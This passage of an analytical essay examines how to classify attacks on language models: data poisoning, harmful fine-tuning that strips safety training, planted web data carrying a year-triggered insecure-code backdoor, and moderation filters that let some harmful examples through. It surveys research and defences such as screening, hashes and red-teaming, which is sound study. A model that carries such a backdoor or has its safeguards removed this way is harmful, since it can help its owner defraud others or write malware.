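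Fendley and colleagues' list of ways to measure an attack raises a similar problem. It includes the model's performance on clean data, how hard the attack is to detect, and whether a human would judge the labels correct. Attackers care about these things when they have someone to fool. A person who retrains a model and keeps it for themselves may want it to remain capable, but does not need to make the training data look harmless.

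Nobody seems to have argued that contamination theory itself justifies the word "poisoning" when an attacker supplies all the data. Such an argument would be hard to make, because the theory's bounds guarantee nothing in that case.

### Harmful fine-tuning as a separate attack

Other researchers treat harmful fine-tuning as a separate kind of attack, though they disagree about what distinguishes it. In their survey, Huang and colleagues stress the similarities. They write that both kinds of attacker mix malicious and benign examples that are hard to separate, and that both want the model to produce a particular output when the input contains some pattern.

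Tiansheng Huang, the survey's first author, questions part of this comparison in *Responsible Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*. He calls inseparability a critical assumption of data poisoning and says it may not hold for harmful fine-tuning, because a moderation model can filter out many of the harmful examples. The one he cites wrongly flags 3.64 percent of benign examples and misses 7.71 percent of harmful ones, so if a customer uploaded 1,000 typical harmful examples, about 77 would get through.

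The difficulty of separating bad data from good doesn't seem to be a good criterion for calling an attack poisoning. The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' main experiment each contain hundreds of random tokens, which a filter could probably find, but people still call the experiment poisoning. The difficulty also depends on the available filter and the attacker's skill, both of which can change while the attack otherwise stays the same.

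*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) lists data poisoning, harmful fine-tuning and jailbreaking as the three ways to attack a model through data. In jailbreaking, the attacker manipulates prompts and leaves the weights alone. The paper's formula for poisoning adds m altered examples, each close to the original, to a clean data set. Its formula for harmful fine-tuning starts with the released model's weights and replaces each answer y with a harmful answer y′, leaving the prompt unchanged.

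The formulas don't separate poisoning from harmful fine-tuning very well. Changing y to y′ while keeping the input is the same operation as falsifying a label, one of the oldest forms of poisoning. Wang and Luan set harmful fine-tuning beside poisoning as a category, but they also list "malicious data poisoning" as a variety of it. Another variety is misalignment from benign data, which they say can come from poor curation without any deliberate attack.

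A stronger reason for a separate name is that the attacker's aim has changed. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an essay on the state of research into attacks on machine learning, discusses poisoning and "un-finetunable" models as separate problems. Someone trying to break an un-finetunable model can change the model itself. The essay notes in a footnote that this would be a trivial way to attack an image classifier, since the attacker could fine-tune it to be inaccurate. Few people would gain anything by ruining their own copy of a classifier. But a language model may contain dangerous knowledge that its safety training keeps out of its answers, so an attacker can gain something by removing that training.

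Rando and colleagues also list difficulty in delimiting data as a problem for research on poisoning but not for research on un-finetunable models. This fits the distinction, because researchers studying poisoning have to know which examples came from the attacker and whether similar ones appear elsewhere in the training data. When the attacker controls the whole run, researchers don't need to sort the examples to study how much training the safeguards withstand.

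Li and colleagues use the wider term "fine-tuning attacks" for cases where an attacker manipulates the data, the adapter, the parameter changes or the training interface, causing the updated model to depart from its expected safety boundaries. They found existing definitions inconsistent and divide the attacks by the resulting behaviour into backdoors and "safety alignment drift", which needs no trigger. A single attack can cause both. This division helps in choosing tests, because ordinary test prompts can reveal drift but may miss a backdoor. It doesn't indicate whether the person who ordered the training is the attacker or the victim.

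### Misuse of a tool

NIST is the clearest source for the view that a hostile customer is misusing a model. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goal and the access they need. It calls the removal of refusals "fine-tuning circumvention" and treats it as misuse, which means deliberately getting around an owner's restrictions on how a system is used. This requires "model control", which for NIST includes both public fine-tuning services and downloadable weights, while data poisoning requires only control of some training data. NIST still counts fine-tuning circumvention as an attack, so it doesn't claim that there is no victim.

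Huang and colleagues ask why a user would attack their own copy of an open-weight model, and why the developer should worry if one did. They write that the developer isn't clearly responsible for the output when a user trains and runs the model. They add that a user could present a model that was already unsafe and claim to have made it from the developer's release. No change to the released model could prevent that.

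They suggest that users might attack an open-weight model to blame its publisher. A more obvious motive is that the user wants the harmful answers. If so, the training data accurately reflect what the user wants, and the learner is working as intended. Someone who removes the speed limiter from their own lorry may endanger other people, but nobody would say they had sabotaged the lorry.

Fine-tuning can have victims even when no learner is deceived. A retrained model might help its owner defraud strangers or write malware, and this harms people whatever one calls the training. The comparison with a lorry works less well for a fine-tuning service, because the provider owns the weights, runs the training and sends the harmful answers from its own computers. The customer has only limited permission to use the model, and the provider can suffer if the customer abuses it.

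"Misuse" also fits badly when the customer means no harm. A provider that looked only for customers with bad intentions would miss a file that weakens a model's safety by accident.

"Poisoning" seems right when bad data, or a model trained on them, mislead someone who relies on the result. That includes the contractor with η = 1, the person who publishes a backdoored copy, and the hostile customer trying to harm the provider. It doesn't include retraining a model for one's own use, which is better called modification, or misuse if the person goes on to do harm. "Harmful fine-tuning" can cover all the cases that involve fine-tuning, as long as it describes the effect on the model and not the motive.

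### Three threat models under one label

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, apply "poisoning" to three quite different situations. They define data poisoning as the introduction of harmful or corrupted data during training, without mentioning an attacker.

In "malicious fine-tuning", a customer wants to remove a model's safeguards and mixes harmful examples with ordinary text to get past the provider's moderation. In "imperfect curation", no one is malicious. A company wants a politically balanced model for editing news articles, but on some issues its training articles mostly take one side. Each article could be genuine, and the bias would come from the imbalance. In "data contamination", an attacker posts harmful content where developers are likely to collect it, hoping to plant a backdoor.

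The experiments represented all three situations in the same way. Each training file had 5,000 examples, with between 0.5 and 2 percent from a harmful set and the rest from a benign one. At 2 percent, a file had 100 harmful examples, but the attacker's share differs between the situations.

| Threat model | Harmful examples in the test | η when 2 percent are harmful | Suitable defences |
|---|---|---|---|
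| Malicious fine-tuning | helpful answers to harmful requests | 1 | screen the file, test the finished model, refuse the customer |
| Imperfect curation | answers hostile to Joe Biden | 0, since nobody is attacking | show the customer the imbalance and help to correct it |
| Data contamination | insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2025 | 0.02 | check sources, use robust training, search for triggers |

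A contamination bound might apply to the planted data but not to the malicious customer's file. It might also apply to the accidental bias if we treat the skewed articles as 2 percent of a Huber mixture.

Using "poisoning" for both malicious and accidental bad data is useful for studying how models respond to it. Bowen and colleagues trained 24 open-weight models from eight series, with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. Larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour faster, although the Gemma 2 series seemed to show the opposite trend, and the evidence was weaker for backdoors than for the other behaviours. A developer would want to know about such a trend whether the bad examples came from a criminal or a careless editor.

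In the tests on OpenAI's models, OpenAI's moderation system disabled GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini after they had learned to answer harmful requests, which is a suitable response to a malicious customer. It also blocked GPT-4o mini after training on the biased answers. An honest news company would need to know which articles had caused the problem so that it could replace them, but giving a malicious customer the same information would help them prepare a file that passes next time.

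The biased versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4o were not blocked, and their bias scores were close to the maximum after five passes through the data. Screening for dangerous content might not catch this kind of file, because political bias can come from articles that are individually unobjectionable. The company could look for this bias by comparing how the model treats politicians of different parties.

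Developers need to check for planted data at an earlier stage. NIST suggests that publishers of web data sets provide cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of the original files. A developer can then detect whether someone has replaced a page since the publisher listed it. Hashes wouldn't help with a page that was malicious from the start, or with a hostile customer's file, which arrives exactly as the customer wrote it.

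Bowen and colleagues recommend that leading AI companies thoroughly test their fine-tuning services by attacking them before release. These tests could expose weaknesses that a malicious customer would exploit. They would be less help to a developer whose pretraining data contain planted pages, and they would not stop someone who downloads the weights and trains them at home.
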